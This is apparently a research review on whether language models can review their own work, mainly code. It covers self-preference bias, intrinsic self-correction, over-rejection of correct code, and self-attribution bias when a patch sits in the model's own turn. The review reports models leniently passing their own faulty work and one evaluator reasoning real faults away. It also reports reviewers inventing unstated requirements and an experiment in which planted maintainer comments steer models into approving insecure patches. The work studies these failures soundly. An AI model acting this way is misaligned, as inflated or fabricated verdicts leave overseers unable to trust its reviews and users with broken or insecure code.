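Self-preference matters less if the judge can't tell good code from bad. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models write Java and Python functions, then judge their own functions, one another's and human-written ones, given only a description and the code. They compared the verdicts with test results, after discarding problems whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions but also 50% of the faulty ones, even though it hadn't written most of the faulty ones. For Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the faulty ones. These models are several generations old, but the set-up is very close to specification-only review.

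*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) studied preference directly, using more recent models and short Python tasks. It first tested self-recognition by showing a model a single solution and asking whether the model had written it. Five models scored between 49% and 58%, where 50% is chance. The score averages a model's accuracy on its own code and its accuracy on other code, because some models give nearly the same answer every time. GPT-5 did not answer yes for any of 1,668 solutions, including its own.

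When the models chose between two solutions, some appeared to recognize their own code well, mostly because models tended to claim the longer, better-documented solution. Across 14 pairings, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often their own solution was the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 83.9% against DeepSeek-V3, whose code is usually shorter than Haiku's, but only 31.5% against GPT-5, whose code is usually longer.

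To test preference, the researchers showed each judge two solutions without saying which model wrote them. They asked which was better and told the judge to put correctness first and ignore comments and formatting. A third model then judged the same pairs. Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of pairs, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Haiku's in 63.4%. This 11.8-point difference was the study's only clear case of self-preference. It did not come from better code, since Haiku and DeepSeek's combined preference for their own solutions hardly changed when the researchers looked only at pairs where both solutions passed the tests or both failed.

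Much of Haiku's preference for its own code came from a preference for documented code. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, a short description at the top of a Python function, Haiku chose that solution 84% of the time. It also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when it judged code by Gemini and DeepSeek, none of it its own. Gemini also documents its code, and Haiku showed no preference for its own solutions over Gemini's.

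The researchers then normalized the code by removing comments, docstrings and type annotations and giving local variables neutral names, without changing how the programs behaved. Haiku's preference fell from +11.8 points to −1.1, which is not significantly different from zero. Normalization made many pairs identical, leaving 184 of 254 to compare, so the second test could have missed a small preference. The normalized code still contained enough traces of authorship for a simple classifier trained on it to identify GPT-5's solutions with 93–96% accuracy. The models that judged the solutions, which had no such training, did no better than 58%.

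These results support the explanation based on familiar style over the one based on recognition. They also suggest stripping comments before the review as an easy precaution. This would also remove any explanations the author left in the comments, such as the claim that all holidays fall on weekdays, but the reviewer would lose genuine documentation too. Barkhordar and Thapa caution that most of their judges were small or fast models and that the solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines. The preference may look different in a large program with many design decisions.

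### From preferring to passing

In most of these experiments, a judge chooses between two answers. A fresh instance reviewing the business-day function has to find faults in a single piece of code, so we can't directly infer its rate of missed faults from a preference rate.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a judge scores each artifact by adding its apparent quality, a bonus if the judge's own model wrote it, and random noise. The noise is normally distributed, and the bonus is half its standard deviation. Between two equally good artifacts, the judge will choose its own model's 64% of the time, because even a small bonus matters when quality is equal. In a review, the judge instead passes any artifact whose score exceeds a fixed mark, and the effect of the bonus depends on how serious the artifact's fault appears.

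| Average score of the faulty artifact, without bonus | Passed without bonus | Passed with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the pass mark (2 standard deviations) | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Slightly below (0.5) | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| Far above (2), because the judge hardly registers the fault | 97.7% | 99.4% |

The same 64% preference rate adds 2 to 19 percentage points to false acceptance in these cases. It nearly triples the chance of passing an obvious fault, though that chance stays low. It barely changes the chance of passing a fault like counting both end dates if the fresh instance interprets "between" as the author did and so misses the fault.

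Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured pass-or-fail verdicts directly. They turned 5,685 hidden tests from 177 programming problems into separate criteria and had twelve judges decide whether a program met each one. They calculated how often each judge wrongly marked a failed test as passed, then divided the judge's rate for its own programs by its rate for programs from unrelated model families. This ratio is close to the coincident-failure ratio, but it uses other models' natural errors instead of planted ones.

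The ratio was significantly higher than 1 for eight of the twelve judges and not distinguishable from 1 for the other four. It was 1.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio reflects both few false passes on other models' code and more on its own. A ratio of 20 could mean a rise from 0.5% to 10% or from 4% to 80%, so a team would need the rates themselves to know how many faults get through.

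Test difficulty may explain part of the ratio of 20. A strong model fails mostly hard tests, while weaker models also fail easy ones, where a judge can spot the failure more readily. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and for the quality of the judge, but the ratio isn't adjusted for either. It also doesn't show whether the judge is lenient toward familiar code or repeats a misunderstanding of the task, since both lead it to mark a failed test as passed.

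In a separate comparison on instruction-following tasks, the researchers found the bias much weaker when judges checked individual criteria than when they chose between two answers. To study work without objective tests, they used medical conversations with criteria written by people and took the majority vote of five models as the standard. GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to wrongly credit its own responses as those of unrelated models, while Llama 4 Maverick was 0.71 times as likely.

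## Why does self-critique without an external signal often fail?

A reviewer can fail by passing faulty work or by objecting to correct work, which someone may then change for the worse. Researchers have studied both failures mostly in same-session self-review, where a model answers a question, criticizes its answer and revises it. They call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no new information along the way.

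### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then critiques and revises every answer. If it repairs 30% of the 20 wrong answers, it gains six. If it also spoils 10% of the 80 right ones, it loses eight and ends up with 78. In general, if p is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers the model repairs and s the share of right answers it spoils, accuracy changes by

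(1 − p)r − ps

The loop helps only if r/s is greater than p/(1 − p), where r is the model's chance of repairing a wrong answer, s is its chance of spoiling a right one, and p is its initial accuracy. At 80% accuracy, r must be more than 4 times s, and at 95%, more than 19 times. With the same critique, a model that starts at 50% gains ten points, while the stronger model loses two.

Self-critique corrects a wrong answer only if the model detects the error and then finds the right answer. The model can also reject a right answer by mistake and replace it with a worse one, so a model that judges its answers poorly can lower its accuracy even if it is good at revising.

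### When correct labels stop the loop

Several early papers reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of those experiments and found that the gains depended on having the correct answers, which the earlier researchers had used to stop the correction loop as soon as the model was right.

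Huang and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the first two tasks. The researchers set HotpotQA aside in their analysis because it had only 100 questions.

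| Model | Task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With correct labels stopping the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
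| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

A loop that uses the correct labels revises only wrong answers, so even random guessing raises the score. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so if GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the options it hadn't yet tried, two rounds with labels would have raised its score from 75.8% to about 88%. Its actual score of 89.7% is therefore little evidence that it can critique its own answers.

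Some of the declines are small. GPT-4-Turbo's final drop on GSM8K amounts to three questions, because every model except GPT-3.5 answered a sample of only 200 questions on each of these two tasks. The declines for Llama 2, and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, are far too large to be chance. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. The researchers suggest that the wrong options on CommonSenseQA often look relevant, and that a request to find problems pushes the model toward one of them. The wording of the request also mattered. After one round on GSM8K, Llama 2 fell to 43.5% with the default request to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when asked to verify whether the answer was correct. None of the wordings the researchers tried raised accuracy.

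Huang and colleagues also traced one reported gain from self-correction to an incomplete first prompt. In an earlier study, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and self-correction raised the share it covered from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt didn't clearly say that the text must include every concept, while the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

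A self-critique loop calls the model several times, and a team could instead use those calls to generate separate answers and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which copies of one model read and criticize one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 answer was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and voting reached 85.3%. With nine, debate reached 83.0% and voting reached 88.2%. One possible reason is that voting relies on the copies making errors independently, and they no longer do so once they read one another's answers. The researchers did not run the same comparison for the critique loop, but voting would have beaten a loop that lowers accuracy.

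### Finding an error and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of shuffled objects, and marked the first wrong step in each. The mistakes were plain. In one solution, the model dropped a word from the list it was sorting. People annotated four of the five kinds of puzzle, and they almost always agreed on where the first mistake was.

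Five models had to name the first wrong step in a solution or say that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. PaLM 2, reviewing its own solutions, was right at most 24.7% of the time. When the models checked each step separately and wrote out their reasoning, they were more likely to report mistakes in solutions that contained none. The study also used each model's search for mistakes to predict whether the final answer was wrong. In two thirds of the combinations of model, task and prompt, these predictions were worse than calling every answer wrong.

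To test repair, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake. The model generated a new version of that step, with up to eight attempts to get a different one, and continued from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and made 0% to 11% of the right ones wrong. When the researchers chose the location at random, the model corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers.

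Knowing the mistake's location roughly doubled or tripled the repairs on most tasks, which supports the paper's claim that detection is the bottleneck. But even with the location, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, and the random trials show that some repairs came merely from trying again. Tyen and colleagues also simulated detectors of varying quality. On most tasks, repairs outweighed spoiled answers once the detector was right about 60% to 70% of the time, a level none of the models reached overall. Whether correction improves accuracy also depends on the starting accuracy. With the repair and spoilage rates for shuffled objects, a model that starts at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%, even with perfect knowledge of where the mistakes are.

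In the business-day function, pointing out the line that subtracts the holidays would probably be enough for the author model to fix it. Pointing out the line that counts the end dates would help less, because the model would probably write it the same way again. To fix that line, it would have to be told what the company meant by "between".

Error detection isn't poor on every task. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model could often locate a single error in a chain of arithmetic or an equation. But the researchers had planted those errors, so the result doesn't show that a model can find its own errors.

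### Conditions for a fair test

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and traced much of the disagreement about self-correction to experiments that answered different questions. To test whether a model can correct itself unaided, the model that gave the answer must also give the feedback, without extra information, and nobody may use the correct answers during the correction loop. The first answer must also be the best the model can produce, so the first prompt has to state the task as fully as the feedback prompt does.

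Whether self-correction is worth using is a separate question, which requires comparing it with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computing, such as voting, or generating several answers and picking the best. Kamoi and colleagues found that many studies had not made this comparison. They also say that researchers should test strong feedback prompts before reporting that self-correction fails, and note that most studies, including that of Huang and colleagues, used simple ones.

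By these standards, they found no study that showed a prompted model successfully correcting itself, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable external feedback or had been trained on large amounts of correction data, often more than 100,000 examples.

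### Newer models and tasks that are easy to check

The finding that self-correction lowers accuracy no longer holds in general. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction without any external signal on five newer models. Averaged over the models, it improved results on every benchmark. The largest gains were on satisfiability problems, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. The table compares results on these problems with results on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as percentages of all questions.

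| Model | Task | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Satisfiability | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.75 | 13.25 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | BBEH, other questions | 35.3 | 14.1 | 2.4 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH, other questions | 80.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 82.3 |

When Haiku could check its answers by substitution, it changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, however, it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only a fifth of its wrong ones. Across the BBEH tasks, the average gain tended to be larger when answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), although two other language models rated the verifiability.

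Stav and colleagues did not compare the loop with voting, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. They also left out code and long-form writing. Their results still agree with the exceptions Kamoi and colleagues identified, and they suggest that a reviewer is most useful on requirements it can check by working through a case. For example, a reviewer that tries the business-day function on a week with a Saturday holiday will find that the total is one too low.

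### Reflection in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them with rewards for correct final answers. The chain often contains remarks such as "wait, let me check", which look like self-correction. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often these apparent corrections change the outcome. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to mark each point where a solution reached a candidate answer. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

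More than 90% of the reflections did not change the answer. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures understate how much reflection helps, because many first answers are already right. If a model is right 70% of the time at first and reflection adds three percentage points, reflection must be correcting at least a tenth of the wrong answers. The figures also leave out any correction a model makes before its first answer. Still, the models spent much of their effort confirming what they had already concluded, and they reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

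*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit from the check that DeepSeek-R1 often makes after giving an answer. The check fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the format. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million solutions by small Qwen and Llama models and found that about 6% changed strategy in the middle of the reasoning. Those solutions were usually less accurate than the rest. This doesn't prove that changing strategy does harm, because models may do so more often on hard problems.

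Their other experiment is more encouraging for review. They asked the model to reconsider and answer again, with a prompt that gave no information about whether its first answer was right. They then compared the results by how uncertain the model had been the first time, measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. Where it had been most uncertain, the second attempt improved accuracy on all three tasks, including by 8.4 points on mathematics. A plausible explanation is that an uncertain model's answers vary between runs, so a second attempt has a real chance of differing from the first.

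Training can improve self-correction. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which trains a model on its own first and second attempts. On a set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy rose from 60.0% on its first attempt to 64.4% on its second, with 5.8% of all answers changing from wrong to right and 1.4% from right to wrong. With Self-Refine, a method that relies on prompts alone, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 51.8%, with 3.2% of answers corrected and 4.2% made wrong. SCoRe still relies on an external signal, because its training needs a reward for correct answers, but that signal comes before the review.

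Training a model on long reasoning may make it a much better author without making it much better at reviewing what it wrote. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions that stopped at the first candidate answer or continued through reflection to later ones, up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on the longest solutions scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better reflection.

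### Rejecting code that meets its requirements

Specification-only review usually produces a verdict and a list of faults, so over-rejection is easier to see than in a loop. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked whether the code met the requirement, without letting the models run it. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table gives the false rejection rate on HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks, with the false acceptance rate in parentheses.

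| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% (2.4%) | 58.5% (0.0%) | 73.2% (0.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% (2.4%) | 34.1% (1.2%) | 36.0% (0.6%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% (8.5%) | 23.2% (7.3%) | 34.1% (5.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% (17.1%) | 86.6% (6.7%) | 84.1% (6.1%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% (6.7%) | 31.1% (14.6%) | 48.8% (4.9%) |

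Every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and more when it also had to offer a repair. For most models, asking for more than a verdict made the reviewer stricter without making it better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. The models had to give the verdict before the explanation, so they didn't arrive at rejections through written reasoning. The request for a repair itself seems to have made rejection more likely.

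Suppose an author gets 80 of 100 functions right, and GPT-4o reviews them with these error rates. Asked only for a verdict, it would object to about 21 correct functions and nearly all 20 faulty ones. With the fullest prompt, it would object to about 59 correct functions and all 20 faulty ones, so three out of four objections would be mistaken. If the author then revised every function that drew an objection, it would risk breaking most of the functions it had gotten right. A team that must catch every fault might accept this if someone checks each objection before changing the code.

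Jin and Chen sorted the explanations given for false rejections, meaning rejections of correct programs. Of these, 48% cited a logic flaw that was unspecified or didn't exist, 14% a requirement that wasn't in the specification, 13% a supposed mistake at a boundary, and 12% a misreading of the specification. Even when GPT-4o was right to reject a program, its explanation with the fullest prompt named the right type of bug only 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the benchmark, according to a GPT-4o judge. Testing the original program against the proposed repair removed most of the false rejections.

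Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. The benchmarks treat one program as correct, but a short description can allow more than one reading, and a reviewer that read "between" differently from the benchmark's author would count as wrong. The low false acceptance rates should also be read with caution, because most of the faulty programs contained planted bugs. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, where models had made the errors themselves, GPT-4-turbo accepted far more of the faulty functions, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

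### Another sample and no new fact

Most of the loop experiments kept the first answer in the conversation, so they can't show how much of the failure came from the presence of that answer and how much from the model's weights. Their repair and spoilage rates therefore don't carry over directly to a fresh instance. A fresh instance also lacks new information, though, because the author already had the specification and wrote the artifact. It can work through both more carefully, but it has no more evidence than the author had about what the company wanted.

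Self-critique without an external signal adds another sample of the same model's judgment, and the value of that sample depends on how often the model makes the error. In the business-day example, the author model mishandles weekend holidays in one session out of twenty. A majority vote of three separate sessions would reduce the chance of that error from 5% to 0.7%. But the model wrongly counts both end dates in nineteen sessions out of twenty, so the same vote would raise the chance of that error from 95% to 99.3%.

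A reviewer that sees the finished code may notice more than a vote would reveal, but agreement among several fresh instances is still weak evidence that their reading is right. If they disagree, the employee has good reason to go back to the specification and say what "between" means.

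## What does clearing the context remove?

The self-critique experiments did not show how much of the failure came from the conversation. Other researchers have tested this by giving the same model the same work and changing only where the work appears or what surrounds it.

### Why a new session might help

When the author model reviews the business-day function in the same session, its context still contains its plan to subtract the holidays at the end and its report that the code works. A model that has stated a plan usually goes on to follow it. A fresh instance sees neither the plan nor the report, so it has to decide from the specification how holidays should count and then compare its answer with the code.

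The conversation can also contain a reason to ignore the fault. Suppose the author considered weekend holidays and dismissed them, reasoning that official lists name only weekdays. A reviewer in the same session reads this argument before looking at the code again. A fresh instance sees the argument only if the author repeated it in a comment.

A new session also gives the model less to read. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, estimates that a working session often grows past 50,000 tokens (fragments of text), while a review session needs about 5,000. Song cites earlier findings that models make less use of material in the middle of a long text and perform worse as the text gets longer.

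Clearing the context may remove facts that the specification lacks. If the employee mentioned during the conversation that a parcel sent on Friday and delivered on Monday takes one business day, a same-session reviewer can use that remark to correct the count, but a fresh instance can use it only if someone adds it to the specification.

Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, its coding agent, advises users to have a fresh context review the code because the model "won't be biased toward code it just wrote." It suggests a sub-agent that sees the changes and the review criteria but not the reasoning behind the changes. It also warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, which fits the high false rejection rates that Jin and Chen measured.

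OpenAI's *Best practices* for its coding agent Codex also tells users to review work before accepting it and describes a command for this, but it doesn't ask for a fresh context. It advises keeping to one thread per problem because this "preserves the reasoning trail." This applies to doing the work, where the trail is useful, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's advice. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes another approach, which is to train a dedicated code reviewer and let it search the whole repository and run the code.

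Neither guide supports its advice with measurements. In an Anthropic post about building applications with Claude, an engineer reports that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. Using a separate evaluator helped a great deal but didn't remove the leniency. In early runs, the evaluator identified real faults, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to revise the evaluator's instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable. The evaluator also clicked through the running application, so the improvement can't be attributed to the separate context alone.

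### The same patch as the model's own turn

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's rating of a piece of work changes when the work appears as the model's own earlier turn. Ten models wrote patches (code changes) for issues in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The models then rated the patches for correctness on a ten-point scale, and the projects' tests showed which patches worked. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that there would be enough wrong patches to study.

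The study compared three formats. In the baseline, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new context, as it would for a fresh instance. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response. Self-attribution bias is how much more favorable the rating is in the last two formats than in the baseline. The patch is identical in every format, so a preference for a particular style of code can't explain the difference.

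If the bias raised every rating equally, a reviewer could still tell good patches from bad ones just as well. Khullar and colleagues checked this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random ratings would give 0.5.

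Suppose a model rates three passing patches 8, 9 and 9 and three failing patches 3, 5 and 7. Every passing patch outranks every failing one, so the AUROC is 1. If the model adds one point to all six ratings, the AUROC stays at 1, but a team that accepts any patch rated 8 or higher will now accept a failing one. If it instead adds two points to only the failing patches, one of them reaches 9, the AUROC drops to 0.78, and no pass mark can fully separate the two groups.

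According to the paper, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given 100 pairs, each with one passing and one failing patch, the model would rank about one pair wrongly in the baseline, eight in the previous-turn format and eleven in the same-turn format.

But it is unclear who gave the ratings behind the figure of 0.99. One passage of the paper attributes it to models rating their own patches in the baseline format. Another attributes it to models rating a different model's patches in the previous-turn and same-turn formats. The researchers' blog post, also called *Self-Attribution Bias*, agrees with the second passage but mentions only the same-turn format. A figure caption describes a third comparison, in which GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code, while the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor.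 The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 measures what a new context would restore only if the first description is correct, because under the others the author or the reviewer also changes.

The ratings are better evidence for the bias than the AUROC figures. GPT-5 gave its own failing patches inflated ratings in the self-attributing formats, while its baseline ratings stayed mostly unchanged. Ratings of its passing patches rose less. The bias therefore seems largest for faulty work, where it does the most harm.

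Khullar and colleagues also tested approval decisions. They added fake comments from a project maintainer to the code to steer the model toward insecure patches. They kept only the cases where the model had followed the comments, so every approval was a false acceptance. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format presented the patch as its own. How many more insecure patches the model approves as a result depends on its baseline approval rate.

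### Whose turn it is matters more than whose name is on it

Telling a fresh instance that it wrote the code had little effect on its leniency when Khullar and colleagues tested this with insecure patches in the baseline format. They told the model that the patch was its own, told it that another model had written it, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. But in the earlier experiment with swapped labels on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the labels on one of the two collections, so explicit labels may matter more for some models or tasks.

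Even when the patch was in the model's own turn, the bias in the code experiments was usually much weaker or absent if another model had written the patch. It was strongest when the patch was in the rater's own turn and the rater had written it. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognize their own work in some way, though the experiment doesn't show how. A model's own patch may simply fit better in its turn than another model's patch, because the model assigns it a higher probability.

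In the discussion under the *Self-Attribution Bias* post, Khullar reports minimal systematic leniency when models rate their own patches rather than other models' patches in the baseline format, which is the relevant comparison for a fresh instance. This suggests that a new context removes most of the leniency in this setting, though it doesn't rule out self-preference, which other experiments found in some judges of code.

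Longer reasoning didn't have the same effect. The bias didn't consistently decline when the researchers let Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before rating the security of a patch. They suggest that longer reasoning sometimes weakens the bias because it makes the final text less like what the model would have written directly.

The results also expose a problem with testing reviewers on another model's work. Asking the author a follow-up question costs less than opening a new session, because the software can reuse its processing of the conversation. A team might compare the two options on stored patches from another model and find that they perform about equally well. The follow-up question could still perform worse once the author is rating its own patches, and the test would not detect this, so the test has to use work by the model that will do the reviewing.

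The conversations in these experiments were short. The model wrote each patch in a single step, so the context contained no abandoned designs or long arguments. Khullar and colleagues say they did not study sessions with many turns or those where software replaces the early conversation with a summary. The bias might be larger after hours of work, or it might fade as the patch gets further back in the conversation.

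### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, since revised, Tsui (2025) tested whether models fail to correct themselves because they can't see the error or because they don't look for it. Tsui put the same wrong statement either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. For example, after the user asked for the sum of 1 and 1, either the user's message or the model's reply would include the claim that the answer is 3. The model then continued, and another model checked whether it reached the right final answer. If a model can correct the claim in the user's message, it has the knowledge to correct it in its own reply.

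Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own reply, the blind spot is 65%. It is zero if the model recovers equally often in both cases, and negative if it recovers more often from errors in its own reply.

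The errors came from three sets of tasks: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school mathematics problems with a planted reasoning error, and 448 language-model solutions, containing real errors, to harder mathematics problems. Across 14 open models that answer without long reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 83% to 97% over the three sets. Tsui also tested two closed models and found blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

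Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, which would bring 64.5% down to about 7%. The word contains no information about the error. For several pairs of models, adding it also closed most of the accuracy gap between a model that answers directly and a related model that reasons first. The table shows average accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply.

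| Model that answers directly | No addition | With "Wait" | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. Ordinary training conversations almost never contain a reply that makes a mistake and then corrects it, while examples written by reasoning models contain many words such as "wait" and "however". After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, even though few of the examples were about mathematics.

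Tsui also compared the internal states of two small models when the same error came from the user and when it was in their own reply. On average, the states differed in a consistent direction. Shifting the models' states along this direction, toward those for errors from the user, made the models correct more errors in their own replies. "Wait" barely moved the states in this direction, so it seems to trigger correction in another way.

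### How much of the blind spot applies to review

A team can't use the 64.5% figure to predict how many more errors a fresh instance will find than a same-session reviewer. In Tsui's experiment, the model could finish its answer without being asked to check it. Same-session self-review explicitly asks the model to look for faults, and that request may have some of the effect that "Wait" had.

The blind spot also nearly disappears in reasoning models. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, it was 11% on the trivial questions and slightly negative on both sets of mathematics problems. Khullar and colleagues did find bias in reasoning models, but they had models rate their own finished work, whereas Tsui measured whether a model recovers from an error while it is still answering. The two findings are compatible, because a model could recover well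 from errors mid-answer and still rate its finished work leniently.

A model may never have made the planted errors itself, so Tsui also collected errors in mathematics and factual answers that models had really made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of their own errors that the models knew enough to catch. An explicit request for review may help models catch some of the rest, but moving the errors alone led them to correct few of the errors they really make, which matter most to a team.

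Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical mechanism for the blind spot. They use a matrix to represent how a small disturbance in the model's internal state passes through later steps. The matrix's spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues and determines whether the disturbance grows or shrinks when the matrix is applied repeatedly. They argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then persists in the state and the model can't detect it. A word such as "Wait" is supposed to help if its effect on the state, measured by a number κ between 0 and 1, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

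The formula gives a threshold of zero when ρ is 1 and −0.2 when ρ is 1.5, so in the cases where the theory predicts a blind spot, any word that changes the state at all should remove it. Yet Tsui found that "But" and "However" worked less well than "Wait". The theory also distinguishes errors that the model generated from errors that someone inserted as fixed text, but Tsui inserted the error as fixed text in both locations. Petrova and Vejsiu report a close match between their predictions and measured blind spots, but their proof doesn't explain Tsui's experiment, as they intended it to.

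### Fresh and same-session reviews side by side

Song ran the most direct test of the practice, using the 30 artifacts already described, with their 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced ten Python programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. In one program, a Korean business-day calculator, a planted error made the code skip only days numbered 6 or higher. Python numbers the days of the week from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, so the program counted Saturdays as business days.

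The same model then reviewed every artifact in four ways, with three runs of each, for 360 reviews. A program compared each finding with the list of planted errors, using its location in the text, its keywords and the type of error. Precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

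A reviewer that reports four findings, one of which matches one of the five planted errors, has a precision of 25%, a recall of 20% and an F1 score of 22%. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. The table gives averages over all the reviews that Song kept. The p-values compare each condition with the fresh session that saw only the artifact.

| Review | Findings per artifact | Precision | Recall | F1 | p-value |
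|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | |
| Same session, one review | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
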